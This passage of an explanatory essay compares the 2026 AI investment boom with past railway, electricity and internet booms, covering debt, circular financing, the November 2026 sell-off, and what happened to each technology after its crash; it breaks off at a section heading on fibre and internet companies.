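# The AI Boom, Past Technology Booms, and Whether Stopping a Technology Early Would Have Mattered

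## The difference between a market crash, a shutdown and a reversal

The AI boom is the surge in the use of artificial intelligence and in spending on the software, chips and data centres behind it. It began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People and firms adopted chatbots faster than earlier kinds of computing, and EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), a briefing by a network of economists, credits the boom with a significant share of recent American economic growth. To judge where it will lead, commentators compare it with earlier technology booms, especially those in railways, electricity and the internet. Each of those booms ended in a crash that ruined many investors, but people still use the technologies every day.

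People draw two opposite conclusions from this record. Some expect the AI bubble to burst and AI to go away with it. *AI is not a Bubble*, a forum post, answers readers who "can't wait for the AI bubble to pop" by pointing to voice cloning, faked videos and spam websites, and says the world before these things is gone. Others reason that the internet survived its crash, so nothing can stop AI. Writers seldom make this whole argument in one sentence; they reach it in steps. Built In's *What Past Tech Bubbles Can Teach Us About This One* makes only the modest part of it: "The internet survived the crash; AI infrastructure should do the same." TechRadar's *The AI bubble* starts with the idea that AI will outlast its bubble and ends by describing a race in which "you either launch, or you watch".

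Each argument moves from share prices to the fate of a technology without justifying the step. Film Threat's *Why The “AI Bubble” Will Not Stop AI* corrects part of this mistake by pointing out that in a crash "it is the speculative valuation that collapses, not the functional, underlying technology". A crash alone is therefore unlikely to end AI, although a service that loses money on every user may still close when its backers leave. But this doesn't show that nothing else could end AI. When internet shares crashed in 2000, investors pulled out, but Congress wasn't trying to shut the internet down. The episode is evidence of how the internet withstood a loss of money, not of how it would have withstood a law or a better rival.

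### Why a price can collapse while use grows

A share is part of the ownership of a company, and its price is what buyers will pay for it today. They are buying a claim on the company's later profits. A share that will pay £5 a year for ever is worth £100 to somebody who wants a 5 per cent return, because 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100. If buyers come to expect only £2 a year, the price drops to £40. If they still expect £5 but can now earn 8 per cent elsewhere, it drops to £62.50. Either drop can happen without the company losing any customers.

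According to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), the investor Ruchir Sharma argues that rising bond-market rates could burst the AI bubble and wipe out many of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups, but that the technology would remain.

A bubble is a period in which investors pay more for an asset than its later earnings justify, followed by a sharp fall. This definition concerns prices, not usefulness. People use the word more loosely in ordinary speech. In *No, AI Is Not a Bubble*, Miessler (2025) describes an argument in which one person takes "bubble" to mean hype that dies when events prove it wrong, while the other takes it to mean something real but overpriced and points out that we still have the internet. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), David Risher, the head of the ride-hailing company Lyft, said that AI is in a financial bubble and that the companies inside it are building tools that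 will matter in the long run.

Share prices affect the technology itself mainly through capital expenditure, the money a company spends on things that will last for years. Railroads needed enormous spending on locomotives, stations, terminals and train yards, according to Smithsonian magazine. AI needs data centres, which are warehouses of computers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, raised $27 billion for a single one, according to the economist Simon Johnson and the banker Piero Novelli in Arab News' *Manias, panics and AI*. Such spending pays for the buildout, meaning the track, power lines, fibre or data centres that a technology needs. While investors are eager, a company can sell new shares or bonds to pay for more of it. After a crash it can do so only on bad terms, or not at all, so construction slows, but what has already been built remains.

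Johnson and Novelli follow the historian Charles Kindleberger's 1978 book on manias and crashes in sorting booms by whether they build something useful. The railway booms did, but the Dutch tulip mania of the seventeenth century and, in their view, the American mortgage boom of the early 2000s did not.

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions where people adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. Early power stations sold light, mostly at night, but after electric motors arrived in the late 1880s, the same stations began to run trams and machinery around the clock. Those who put AI in this class point to its range of uses, from writing computer code to reading documents for a bank. If they are right, one disappointing use is weak evidence about the others. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t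 end the AI era. It will fix it*, makes a similar point about valuation, arguing that a single verdict on "the internet" in 1996 would have been useless because parts of it were wildly overvalued and others undervalued.

### Four events

A bust is a collapse in share prices and new investment, whether or not use of the technology also falls. The steep fall in AI-related shares that Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared with the dot-com crash may prove to be one. British railways in the 1840s are a clear example. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that an index of railway shares lost 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Over the same years, the length of line in service rose from 2,536 to 5,996 miles.

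Odlyzko's figures put British railways' yearly revenue at £3,470 per mile in 1845 and £2,100 in 1849. Multiplied by the mileage, that gives total revenue of roughly £8.8 million and £12.6 million, a rise of more than 40 per cent. But each mile had cost about £35,000 to build in both years. For each £100 spent on construction, the railways took in about £9.90 in 1845 and about £6 in 1849, before paying for coal and staff. Promoters had promised lines that would cost around £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a year. The new lines cost 50 to 100 per cent more than promised and mostly earned between £1,000 and £1,500. Passengers and freight kept coming, but shareholders had paid too much for the lines. The major established companies cut their dividends and kept running trains.

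The failure of a single company matters less and can happen at the height of a boom. EconoFact gives the examples of Netscape, once the leading web browser company, and MySpace, once the leading social network. Both lost their lead to rivals while the number of people browsing and socialising online was still growing. Anyone who judged the web by Netscape's decline would have wrongly concluded that the web was shrinking. Similarly, OpenAI could fail and its users could move to a competitor the same week.

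A shutdown is a deliberate stop to a technology, project or product by its owner or a government. Early in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down five operating reactors because it doubted that they would withstand an earthquake. The order stopped those plants. It did not stop nuclear power, and American nuclear capacity grew by about 6 per cent a year between 1980 and 1984 as utilities finished reactors that they had ordered earlier. (The case is not spotless, since orders for new reactors had already collapsed, mainly over cost and weak demand. But that slump began in the mid-1970s, well before the order.)

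A reversal is a lasting fall in the use of a technology that people had already widely adopted. American power stations generated 14 per cent less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, but this was not a reversal, because generation then grew by more than 8 per cent a year until 1941. Canals are a better example. Americans built them in the first half of the nineteenth century and then, according to EconoFact, the railroads made them redundant. Canal investors suffered too, but the canals lost their cargo because railroads were faster, not because share prices fell or canals were banned.

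One of these events can cause another. A government ban on AI would cause a severe market crash, and a crash that left a company short of cash might force it to shut down a product. But a crash doesn't imply that a technology will be reversed, and a technology that survives a crash could still be shut down.

### The four booms most often cited

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, count 63 applications to Parliament for new railways in 1843, 199 in 1844 and another 562 by the end of 1845. Their share index peaked on 8 August 1845 and reached its low on 19 April 1850. Railway investment peaked a few years after share prices, at about 7 per cent of British GDP and half of all investment in the country, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway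 Mania*.

U.S. railroad companies laid 35,000 miles of track between 1866 and 1873 and finished the first transcontinental line in 1869. On 18 September 1873, Jay Cooke and Company, the bank backing a planned second line, declared bankruptcy. PBS's *The Panic of 1873* reports that 89 of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt and 18,000 businesses failed within two years.

Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in September 1882 with 59 customers. About 8 per cent of American homes had electricity by 1907, and about 67 per cent by 1932. The speculation of the 1920s centred on holding companies, firms that own shares in other firms. By the end of the decade, sixteen of them controlled more than three-quarters of the country's generation. After the stock market crash of 1929, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities outstanding went into bankruptcy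 or receivership (control by a court-appointed manager), according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. The most famous was Middle West Utilities, created by the Chicago magnate Samuel Insull. Time reported that its subsidiaries served 5,321 villages and towns in 36 states. When it collapsed in April 1932, Insull insisted that the big utilities under the same management would be unaffected, according to *Spectacular Collapse* (1932) in the Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper.

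Financial History (2023) records that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies, rose by 800 per cent during the internet boom of about 1995 to 2000, then lost 78 per cent between its closing high on 10 March 2000 and 9 October 2002. During the boom, companies also laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre across the United States. Fortune (2025) traces much of that construction to a claim by the telephone company WorldCom that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be more than twelvefold growth a year. Traffic was in fact doubling once a year, far too slowly to fill the cables.

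### Three questions about stopping a technology

Arguments from these booms usually concern whether anyone could have stopped the technology, or could stop AI now. That is three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Whether a technology would have come anyway is a counterfactual question, meaning it asks what would have happened had one thing in the past been different. The answer depends largely on what one imagines removing. Removing one railway promoter in 1845 would have changed very little, since hundreds of others had applications before Parliament, but the effect of removing the steam locomotive is far less obvious. People who disagree about whether a technology was inevitable are often imagining the removal of different things.

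In 1832 the House of Commons approved the London and Birmingham Railway, but the House of Lords blocked it because some noble landowners objected. The bill passed without opposition the next year. Odlyzko quotes an engineer on the line who did not say how the directors had persuaded their opponents. The refusal caused a delay, meaning that it postponed a technology that arrived anyway, and this delay lasted about a year. A thirty-year delay would have mattered much more, even if the railway had been just as certain to arrive eventually. The effect of a stop also depends on what people would have used in the meantime. Even a permanent stop might have done Britain little harm if canals and wagons could have done nearly the same work, but a short one might have done great harm if they could not.

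A technology is harder to stop once it is in wide use, because its opponents have to take something away from people rather than withhold it. When the lords opposed a railway line in 1832, nobody had yet travelled on it. By 1873 American railroads were the country's largest employer outside farming, and anyone who wanted to close them would have faced their workers as well as every farmer and merchant who shipped by rail. Users will still leave of their own accord when something better turns up, as they did with the canals. On the question of reversal, the dot-com crash shows only that people kept using the internet after investors had lost faith in internet companies. It isn't evidence about whether the internet would have appeared without its early builders, or how much a ten-year delay would have mattered.

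## The claim that AI is a bubble, and the evidence in late 2026

People who call AI a bubble usually argue that companies are spending far more on chips and data centres than AI earns, and that lenders and new shareholders are covering the difference. They expect these investors to lose patience before profits are high enough to justify today's share prices, causing prices to fall sharply.

Anyone can more or less check the claims about AI spending and borrowing, and both are true of almost anything that takes years to build. A British railway company in 1845, for example, spent money before it earned any, and most of that money came from other people. The dispute about AI is therefore mainly about future earnings, and the spending matters because it determines how much AI has to earn.

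### The spending and who pays for it

Goldman Sachs expects AI-related capital expenditure of about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026). The European Central Bank's November 2026 review of financial risks cites forecasts that America's biggest technology firms will spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). If spending rose in a straight line between Goldman's two figures, it would also total about $5.5 trillion for 2026 to 2030, though the forecasts may not cover the same companies.

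For years the hyperscalers, the giant companies that rent out computing over the internet, paid for their machines from their own profits. The usual measure of whether they still can is free cash flow, the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital expenditure. A company that generates $100 billion from its operations and spends $110 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of minus $10 billion and must find that money elsewhere. In September, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported one research firm's projection of a $600 billion gap. By November the ECB had found that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most American hyperscalers.

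Companies have borrowed much of the missing money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold more than $100 billion of bonds by the end of 2025, more than three times the average of the previous five years, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (2026).

A larger amount does not appear in the accounts as debt. A hyperscaler can sign a long lease on a data centre that somebody else owns, and the owner can then borrow against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler records the lease only once the building goes into use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports the ECB's estimate that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026. The US Federal Reserve, counting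 seven companies by another method, found more than $3 trillion. Meta, for example, kept the full debt for its $27 billion data centre in Louisiana off its books because the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent of the joint venture behind it. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, call such arrangements "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*.

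Companies that borrow must repay on schedule even if profits come late, whereas shareholders can only wait or sell. If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debt that hyperscalers keep off their balance sheets to move onto them gradually and lower their credit ratings.

The richest companies are a long way from that point. The five big builders together paid $10 billion in interest last year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn*, while Google alone had cash flow of roughly $64 billion in one quarter. ECB president Lagarde (2026) wrote to two members of the European Parliament that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs but that euro-area investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly. The economist Slok (2026) adds that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are supplying much of the money. These investors can hold a twenty-year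 loan to maturity, whereas bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight.

These points make a sudden loss of funding at Microsoft or Alphabet unlikely. They are much less reassuring about neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI chips and have no other business, such as a search engine or online shop, to support them. Patient lenders can still lose money. Croucher reports an ECB warning that even if AI transforms the economy, a debt-fuelled boom may end in overbuilding and losses for creditors.

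### Circular financing

Some of the AI industry's revenue comes from circular financing, in which a seller invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the seller's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on that chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and owns part of its customer, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. The arrangement is legal and can turn out well, since the AI company may use the chips to sell $30 billion of services to the public. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its stake.

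Such deals are common in AI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lichtenberg reports the ECB's finding that these deals inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the company buying its chips. The deals also affect reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, and when its value rises they record the gain as "other income". The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes in its foreword that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

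Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence against a bubble than they seem. In November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier. But most of that revenue is other companies' spending on AI, and the dispute is about whether that spending will pay off. The revenue that matters is what people and firms pay to use AI for their own purposes.

### Whether revenue can catch up

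Comparing a year's AI revenue with all of that year's spending makes the industry look worse than it is, because data centres are used for many years. A fairer comparison is between the revenue and one year's share of the costs. A building that costs $10 billion and lasts twenty years costs $500 million a year, plus power, staff and interest. Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner, so each dollar spent on them adds more to yearly costs.

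Warren and Gildea (2026) compare AI with past technology booms in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, written for the newsletter Exponential View. They estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They argue that companies in past busts built more than customers were paying for, which AI's builders have not done so far.

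The estimate depends on how long chips last. If chips were the whole cost and lasted half as long as assumed, the yearly cost would double and the 143 per cent would fall to about 72. Chips are only part of the cost, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could still matter.

The data centres on order will be harder to pay for. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64 per cent a year to cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years, which would bring it to 2.7 times its current level (1.64 × 1.64). If revenue grew by 30 per cent a year, which is fast for most industries, it would reach only 1.7 times its current level, more than a third short of what was needed. Companies could reduce the revenue they need by cancelling chips that have not yet arrived. That would help the cloud companies but hurt the chipmakers, whose share prices are based on those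 orders.

Anthropic's results are useful here because its customers are mostly outside the industry's cross-investments. According to Fortune's account of its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter, when revenue rose by roughly $6.8 billion, to about 47 per cent in the third, when it rose by roughly $5.4 billion. The industry as a whole needs growth of 64 per cent a year, or about 13 per cent a quarter, so even Anthropic's slower growth is well above that pace.

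Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about three cents on each dollar of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that lenders can convert into shares.) Because the operating loss was so small relative to revenue, the money Anthropic paid for computing that quarter came almost entirely from its customers, not from investors. This is good evidence against the idea that circular deals account for most of the demand. The worry about Anthropic is its future spending commitments of about $895 billion, which equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

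OpenAI's news was worse. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning a full year's revenue at the current rate, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was nearly 20 per cent below its internal target, so the target must have been a little over $60 billion. A company can miss an ambitious target and still be growing, but the miss matters when its share price already assumes it will hit the target.

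### Whether anyone can recognise a bubble in advance

Whether a price was a bubble depends on later earnings, so no one can confirm a bubble until those earnings are known. Economists disagree about how much anyone can tell before then.

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for work on asset prices, is the best-known sceptic of bubble claims. Showing that a share is too expensive requires an estimate of what it should cost, based on a model of future profits and of the return investors want for bearing the risk. If the market price is above that estimate, either investors have overpriced the share or the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint-test problem, since every test of the price is also a test of the model. Wang and Chen accept that their method for diagnosing an AI bubble has the same problem. Fama also counts a price rise as a bubble only if the later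 fall is predictable, and he doubts that anyone has shown that such falls are.

Some theory helps explain why even clever investors may be no guide. Wang and Chen write the price of an asset as

$$P_t = F_t + B_t$$

where $F_t$ is the value of the expected earnings and $B_t$ is the bubble, the part with no earnings behind it. People will hold the bubble part only if they expect it to grow. Suppose investors want 8 per cent a year, and there is a one-in-five chance each year that the bubble part vanishes. It must then grow by 35 per cent in every year it survives, because 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08. An investor who understands all this can still reasonably buy. A price that climbs faster and faster therefore doesn't prove that the buyers are fools, and the presence of careful buyers doesn't prove that there is no bubble.

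Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You answered Fama in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They searched American share prices since 1926 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and in 21 of them the shares fell by 40 per cent or more within the next two years.

Yet the average return after these run-ups was not unusually low, because many of the industries that didn't crash kept climbing. If half of such industries fall by 40 per cent and half rise by 60 per cent, the average return is 10 per cent. So Fama was right that selling every industry that has doubled is not a reliable way to make money. But the risk of a crash was far higher than usual, which matters to lenders and regulators. Greenwood and his colleagues also found that some features of a boom, including volatile prices and heavy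 sales of new shares, helped forecast which industries would crash.

AI companies are now issuing many new shares. In November Anthropic made the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, and OpenAI is preparing for a possible listing next year. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports the ECB's warning that a wave of large IPOs could signal the exuberance typical of a boom's late stage. It is reasonable to conclude from this evidence that AI shares carry a high risk of a crash, but not that a crash is certain or that its timing can be predicted.

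Any bubble may be confined to parts of the AI industry. In May 2026 Wang and Chen described AI as a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the danger in highly valued private AI companies, application start-ups with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They thought the largest listed suppliers had real revenue and high margins. Nvidia, their chief example of a company with solid revenue, later suffered one of the worst falls of the autumn. That may be evidence against their view of where the danger lay, although much of Nvidia's trouble had nothing to do with its sales.

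### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions

The business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch looked for the circumstances in which bubbles form. For *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), they compared 88 technologies over about 150 years, including many that never produced a bubble. A study of famous crashes alone would show that they all had excited investors, but not how often investors get excited without a bubble forming. They found that four things made a bubble more likely.

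One factor is uncertainty about the technology, especially about who will make money from it and how. Investors know that people use AI, but not whether the profits will go to the chipmakers, the cloud companies, the AI developers or the firms that use their models. Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to this uncertainty by making it harder for developers to charge much.

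Another feature of past bubbles is pure plays, companies devoted wholly to the new technology. Investors who bet on AI through Alphabet also had to buy into a search engine and a video site. CoreWeave gave them a more direct bet on AI, and since 19 November Anthropic has given them an even more direct one. Warren and Gildea also list two traits that AI has in common with past busts, pure-play shares and a reliance on outside money.

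Novice investors are the weakest match. Much of the money behind the data centres comes from the professional lenders that Slok describes, and even Anthropic's listing drew institutions as well as the public. A few technology companies do make up so much of the American share indexes that anyone with an ordinary index fund has a large stake in AI and would lose money if those shares fell. But these people are not quite the excited newcomers that Goldfarb and Kirsch had in mind, since they did not buy because of a story about AI.

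The remaining condition is a story, shared by investors, that makes the technology easy to believe in. AI's story of a machine that can do any intellectual work is one of the grandest on record, and AI's advances in mathematics and science keep it in the news. The ECB considers the story itself a risk, warning that "a shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing" (Xinhua, *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics*, 2026).

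AI therefore clearly meets three of the conditions and partly meets another. That puts it among the technologies most prone to a bubble, but the test does not predict the timing. Investors who sold AI shares as soon as the conditions were in place could have missed years of gains.

### The sell-off of November 2026

American interest rates rose in late summer 2026, making it harder for the neoclouds to borrow. The Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October. On 3 November the Democratic Party won a sweeping victory in the midterm elections, and voters in many places backed limits on data centres.

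Technology shares fell the next day and much harder on 5 November, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4 per cent, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a drop of at least 10 per cent from its peak. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes investors who feared that the new Congress would stall construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk around 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity America expected to add in 2028. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since 6 October.

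The political scare is hard to count as evidence of a bubble. If voters block data centres, the companies that planned them will earn less because the law has changed, not because demand fell short. Someone who had valued those companies sensibly in October would still have lost money in November.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then quit amid a personal scandal, and lawmakers and regulators stepped up their scrutiny of the company. The selling continued despite Nvidia's strong results in the third week of November, and many investors hoped that Anthropic's IPO would stop it. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 on Thursday 19 November and closed 17.1 per cent higher. On Friday they fell as low as $83.05 before closing 8.5 per cent down on the day, according to *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%！发生了什么？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. The Nasdaq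 lost about 5.3 per cent that day and about 10 per cent over the week, its worst week since March 2020. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia fell 47.5 per cent, the Nasdaq 17.9 per cent and the S&P 500 11.6 per cent, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026).

AI was only part of the cause. 华尔街见闻 attributes the fall to doubts about the return on AI investment, Nvidia's own problems, the expectation that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, and forced selling by investors who had crowded into the same trades. Higher interest rates hurt fast-growing companies in particular because their profits are further in the future. At 4 per cent interest, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today. At 5 per cent it is worth about $61, which is 9 per cent less, while $100 due next year loses only 1 per cent of its value. The ten-year yield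 on American government bonds was close to 5 per cent by late November. The less technology-heavy Dow Jones also fell by about 8 per cent that week, which is hard to explain by doubts about AI alone.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the S&P 500 went on to have its strongest week since April 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026). Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offer price in the meantime, rose back above $83.

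The recovery stalled on Friday 4 December, when Nvidia fell 7.8 per cent and the Nasdaq 2.4 per cent after news of OpenAI's missed target. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15 per cent gain to a 7 per cent loss within a day's trading in Tokyo. Weak American employment figures pushed bond yields down the same day, which would normally help fast-growing companies. The selling was concentrated in AI, and with an hour of trading left more shares in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen. The day is therefore better evidence of doubts about AI's earnings than the much larger falls of November, though Huang's difficult Senate hearing the day before must explain some of Nvidia's loss. One trader told the Austrian news agency APA, in *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026),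 that investors still lacked the conviction for a lasting turnaround.

### The comparison with 2000, and the bulls' reply

In the Wall Street Journal, Mackintosh compared the autumn's falls in share prices with the dot-com crash, a comparison that fits some shares better than others. The Nasdaq fell by about 34 per cent in the five weeks after its peak in March 2000, nearly twice as much as it lost between 6 October and 20 November 2026. But Nvidia and the neoclouds lost about half their value in 2026, a fall similar in size to that of the dot-com crash's first months. If there is a bubble and it has burst, it has so far burst in AI hardware, not across the whole market.

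The rebound of late November doesn't rule out a longer crash either. The Nasdaq rose by about a third between late May and mid-July 2000, and many people thought the worst was over, but it then fell until October 2002. On the other hand, new American tariffs caused a steep fall in share prices in April 2025, and anyone who sold then missed the climb to the record of October 2026.

Investors who expect prices to rise argue that the November selling had little to do with AI's prospects. The technology analyst Dan Ives, quoted by Croucher, called it a "panic driven sell-off" and blamed the elections, Huang's departure and the Federal Reserve. He thought investors were underestimating an industrial revolution that was only beginning. In October, Albergotti (2026) had argued in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* that money would not be what derails AI.

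The bulls' best evidence is the companies' earnings. Even the ECB acknowledges that the hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations, and Warren and Gildea find that the data centres now running bring in more than they cost. Ives's list of causes is weaker support. The elections and Huang's resignation may explain why shares fell when they did, but they don't show that the earlier prices were right, and a fall triggered by chance events can still leave prices more reasonable. Strong earnings now also don't refute the claim that earnings will fall behind in 2027 and 2028, when the data centres on order come into use. Three in four of the buildout booms in Gildea's historical study ended in a bust, although how much that figure tells us depends on how closely those booms resemble this one.

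Some investors would welcome a slower buildout. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer of Treasury Partners, told Reuters that lower spending would free up cash at the hyperscalers and make the boom last longer. Nvidia now says it will be more selective about financing its customers. If the hyperscalers cut their orders, their free cash flow would recover, and shareholders in Nvidia and the neoclouds would bear most of the loss.

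## What happened to railways, electricity and the internet after their crashes

Share prices fell by between a quarter and nine-tenths in the crashes that ended the four booms people most often compare with AI. People were using each technology more ten years after its crash than before it. Historians have no common measure of use for all four, so the table gives receipts for British railways, freight in ton-miles (one ton carried one mile) for American railroads, power generated for electric utilities, and traffic for the internet.

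| Crash | Fall in share prices | Use before the crash | Use afterwards | Average growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845 | 64% (summer 1845 to end of 1849) | Receipts of £6.1 million in 1845 | £12.7 million in 1850, £26.4 million in 1860 | 10% a year, 1845–60 |
| American railroads, 1873 | 25% (all shares, in the panic alone) | 11.7 billion ton-miles in 1870 | 32.3 billion in 1880, 80 billion in 1890 | 11% a year, 1870–80 |
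| American electric utilities, 1929 | About 89% (September 1929 to July 1932) | Generation in 1929 = 100 | 86 in 1932, more than 170 in 1941 | About 5% a year, 1929–41 |
| Telecoms and internet, 2000 | 78% (Nasdaq, March 2000 to October 2002) | Traffic in 2000 = 1 | About 4 in 2002 | About 100% a year |

The British receipts come from tables in Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). His figure for 1845 is lower than the £8.8 million implied by the per-mile figures in his later paper, but receipts rise steeply in both papers. The American figure of 25 per cent understates shareholders' losses, because prices kept falling until 1877.

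### British railways

Parliament had to approve every new line, because a railway company needed legal power to make landowners sell. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846, but only 8 in 1850. Much of this was never built. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, counts about 8,000 miles approved during the mania and about 4,000 built by the early 1850s.

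Railway construction continued long after investors lost their enthusiasm. Spending peaked at £43.9 million in 1847, two years after share prices did, and in 1850 it was still £13.1 million, the same as in 1845. The way companies sold shares explains much of this lag. A buyer might put down a £1 deposit on a £20 share and owe the other £19, which the company collected in instalments, known as calls, as work proceeded. By 1850 few shareholders wanted to spend more, but they had already spent so much that they preferred a finished line with small returns to an abandoned one with none.

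Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had cost £50 each. They rose to £120, but by the end of 1849 they were worth £20. Charles Darwin, who held shares in a stronger company, was down only about 55 per cent.

Passengers and freight customers had a much better decade. Receipts rose every year from 1845 to 1857, even while share prices slumped. Passenger receipts roughly tripled between 1845 and 1860, and goods receipts grew more than sixfold, overtaking passenger receipts in 1852. But the network grew faster than receipts at first, so receipts per mile did not pass their 1845 level until 1856. The Economist wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but "commercially, they are great failures".

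Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, disputes that the mania was a bubble in the economist's sense. He compared railways with twenty large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. Given their current dividends, size and risk, railway shares looked overpriced for between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the method. When he also allowed for the dividends that companies later paid, railway shares no longer looked overpriced in any week. Railway dividends rose until July 1847, when they averaged 7.2 per cent of the shares' face value, then fell to 2.9 per cent by the end of 1850. On this reading, investors in 1845 foresaw the rise in dividends but not the later fall.

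But Campbell's sample contains only railways that were already running at the start of 1843, and the companies that absorbed them. It leaves out the new lines, whose promoters made the worst forecasts. His result is good evidence that people who bought established railways were not behaving foolishly, but much weaker evidence about the people who paid for the 4,000 new miles.

### American railroads

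American railroads had borrowed much of their money, so many went bankrupt when the boom ended in 1873. Legends of America's *Financial Panic of 1873* reports that about 55 railroads had failed by November of that year and another 60 by the first anniversary of the crisis. Builders laid 7,500 miles of track in 1872 and only 1,600 in 1875. According to Financial History (2023), the industry had no appreciable expansion or new investment until 1879.

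The trains kept running because a court normally handed a bankrupt railroad to a receiver, who operated it while the creditors settled who would own it. Freight nearly tripled between 1870 and 1880, but that comparison spans the crash and doesn't show how much business the railroads lost in the worst months.

Customers got much of the benefit. The average charge for carrying a ton one mile fell from 2.18 cents in 1870 to 1.29 cents in 1880. Multiplying the charge by the freight gives revenue of about $255 million in 1870 and $417 million in 1880. The railroads were doing 176 per cent more work for 63 per cent more money. (Prices in general fell by about a quarter over the decade, so part of the cut in charges was simply deflation.)

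### Electric utilities

Electricity is the only one of the four cases in which use fell for several years, mainly because the Depression had idled factories. An example shows why the holding companies went bankrupt while the power stations they controlled kept running. Suppose a local utility earns 10 a year after running costs, pays 6 in interest to lenders and passes the remaining 4 to its shareholder, a holding company. The holding company borrowed to buy those shares and owes 3 a year in interest, so it keeps 1. If the utility's earnings fall by a fifth, to 8, it can still pay its lenders but passes on only 2, so the holding company cannot pay its interest and goes bankrupt. Some groups stacked several holding companies on top of one another, so a small fall in earnings at the bottom wiped out the companies at the top.

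Congress passed a law in 1935 under which federal regulators broke up most of these groups. The local utilities passed to new owners with their power lines intact. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the holding companies had channelled investment into regional networks before they fell. The large power stations on those networks made electricity much cheaper after about 1914.

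### Fibre and internet companies

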